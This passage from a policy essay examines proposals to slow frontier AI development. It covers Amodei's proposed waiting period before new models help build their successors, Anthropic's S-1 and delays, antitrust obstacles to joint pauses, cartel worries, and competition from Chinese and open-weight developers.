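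He also wants to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the next one. This is the most precise limit in any of the proposals. Safety work would be exempt, and an agency could extend the wait.

The wait would delay the next model by less than its full length, because people and older models could presumably keep working. Suppose researchers work at twice their normal speed with older models and three times their normal speed with the new one, and the next model needs 360 days of work at normal speed. Without a wait, the work takes 120 days. With a 60-day wait, researchers do 120 days' worth during the wait and the remaining 240 in another 80 days, so the work takes 140 days. The 60-day wait therefore delays the next model by only 20 days, and a 90-day wait would delay it by 30. The wait also gives people time to study the new model before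 developers use it to build its successor.

Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which would delay it by about five days in this example. Citing Reuters, Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* how much shorter this wait is than the one Amodei wants the law to require.

Mowshowitz supports most of the plan but doubts that risk reports and tests would have much effect. A developer could write a report that meets the rules but reveals little. He points out that Anthropic itself wrote a safety document to comply with California law, separate from its own policy. The blocking power Amodei proposes partly addresses this problem, but only if the regulator can recognise a bad report.

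Other critics, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, have proposed a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei considers even a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build superintelligent AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

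### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic filed its S-1 between Amodei's two essays. Mowshowitz reads the filing as making all pacing beyond embedded evaluators conditional on the rest of the industry. He also reads it as making "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, the core of Anthropic's business plan, with a warning that the company would lose to rivals if it failed to do this.

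Anthropic would want a speed limit to bind everyone because it expects to depend on the activity that the limit would slow.

Anthropic has still done more on its own than the S-1's general position suggests. According to Freedom Bunker, the filing disclosed that the company had postponed training a new model for more than a month to protect it from theft. This became the six-week delay that Amodei announced in November. He said it was not a response to any incident, as quoted in La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. But Diario TI reports that he presents the company's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic could drop them if its rivals pulled ahead.

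### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some of these agreements, including price fixing and limits on output, as illegal per se, which means companies can't defend them by showing their benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

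A promise by several developers to delay their next models looks a lot like an agreement to limit output. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) argues that a coordinated pause might be the most useful safety measure and also one of the hardest to defend in court. He thinks OpenAI could break the law even by keeping its Charter promise to stop competing with a safer rival and start helping it. Holland & Knight warns that a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement that a court considers illegal per se.

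In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a safety argument much like the one a group of AI developers would make for an agreement to slow down. Engineers had defended a ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court wouldn't accept a defence that treated competition itself as the problem.

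Informal approval from the White House might not protect developers either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies said that officials had known about their scheme to raise prices, and the Court held that even tacit approval gave no immunity. Developers who signed the Accord could still face a lawsuit if they privately added a limit on the pace of AI development.

Developers take less risk under competition law when they share accident reports, test one another's models or agree on technical standards, because each can still choose its own release dates. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. Felstead suggests that they may have left out unreleased models for fear of competition law. Hosting evaluators is safer still, since each company can invite them without an agreement with the others. But the legal risk could return if an evaluator passed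 one company's training schedule to another.

Felstead sets out several ways to reduce the legal risk.

| Option | What it would do | Would it permit a joint pause? |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Protect joint research from per se treatment and from triple damages | Only if Congress added an exception for safety, because the Act excludes limits on output |
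| Copy the exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Let developers share information about dangerous models | No |
| Issue new guidelines | Tell developers which safety cooperation regulators consider lawful | Probably not, since private parties could still sue |
| Ask the Justice Department for a business review | Get the department's view of one planned agreement | Perhaps, for that agreement |

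Triple damages are a serious threat. If customers proved that a joint delay had cost them $1 billion, the developers would owe $3 billion. Felstead's exception for pauses would be narrow and temporary, and officials could review it.

Not everyone believes developers need an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for one "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. A law such as the one Amodei proposed in November would mostly avoid the dispute, because each developer would be obeying a public rule rather than making a deal with its competitors.

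### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

The American Conservative argues that pacing would create a cartel that benefits Anthropic and other established companies, because newcomers couldn't afford to comply. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but doesn't think the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei asked everyone to slow down.

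Leading developers could profit from a joint slowdown even if it made nobody safer. Suppose a developer earns $1 billion a month and spends $3 billion on each new model. If it replaces its model every four months, it makes $250 million a month after paying for the next one. If every developer agreed to wait six months, and sales held up, its profit would double to $500 million a month. Competition authorities therefore have good reason to be suspicious of such an agreement.

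But a speed limit on frontier models would also help companies that are behind, since they could catch up while the leaders waited. Amodei's proposed law would exempt smaller developers. Some critics say Anthropic is ahead and wants to keep its lead, while one quoted by Freedom Bunker says it has fallen behind and wants its rivals to wait. The second charge became more plausible after Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

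Whether the rules would keep out new competitors depends on how much compliance costs. Anthropic reportedly pays Accenture $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate. A start-up that had just reached the frontier might struggle to pay that much. A regulator could reduce established developers' advantage by charging each developer in proportion to its revenue and paying the evaluators itself, which would also make the evaluators more independent.

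Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder, objects that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials who could block a model. An official who disliked a company could hold up its training and call the delay a safety measure, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this a serious concern. Courts can help, as when Judge Lin suspended some of the measures against Anthropic within a month, but even a month's delay could do a lot of damage in a market where leads last about seven weeks.

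### Warnings during a share sale

In June, OpenAI and Anthropic warned that AI was advancing too fast, released their most powerful models yet and filed confidentially to sell shares within a fortnight (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*). Critics call this "doom marketing", or advertising a product by saying how dangerous it is, Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports. Sceptics could also point to the pace of releases after September. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and OpenAI announced GPT-6 Sol minutes later. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing."

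The marketing theory doesn't fit all the evidence. Amodei asked the Senate for regulation in 2023, long before the listing. A company using the danger to sell shares would also probably stress it in its prospectus, but Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's S-1 plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. If Anthropic told investors that safety would cost them little, it may find it harder to accept a long and expensive slowdown later.

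The two motives can also coexist. A chief executive can sincerely fear AI and still know that a reputation for caution attracts customers and staff. An agreement with verification and penalties would depend less on sincerity, because even a company that joined for publicity would have to keep its promises.

### Rivals who don't join

An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers, and nobody can take back a model's weights once a developer has published them. Freedom Bunker cites an index on which Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, published on 4 November, was 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra. Models with similar scores on one index can still differ greatly in ability, and the other estimates put China's leading models roughly half a year to a year behind. But if the gap is as small as the index suggests, the United States would soon lose its lead by slowing down.

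In the earlier example, a wait of 60 to 90 days for each new model would reduce the American lead by about 50 to 75 days a year if Chinese developers didn't slow down. A six-month lead would then last two to four years. This would give the two governments some time to negotiate, but the United States couldn't keep the rule indefinitely without a deal with China or some other way to slow Chinese developers.

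Amodei wants export controls on chips and limits on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. These restrictions give the United States time to slow down, but they also make an agreement with China harder to reach. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes, and expects Chinese developers to struggle to advance the frontier without American models ahead of them.

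Open-weight models cause a different problem, because a developer that publishes its weights gives up control over who uses them. A later agreement can limit only the developer's future models. Anthropic didn't sign an industry letter supporting open-weight models in July, though it said it had "never advocated for a ban", according to Willison. A speed limit could exempt open-weight developers while their models remain well behind the frontier. Once an open-weight model reached a capability threshold, a regulator would have to test it before publication, because a waiting period imposed afterwards would achieve nothing.
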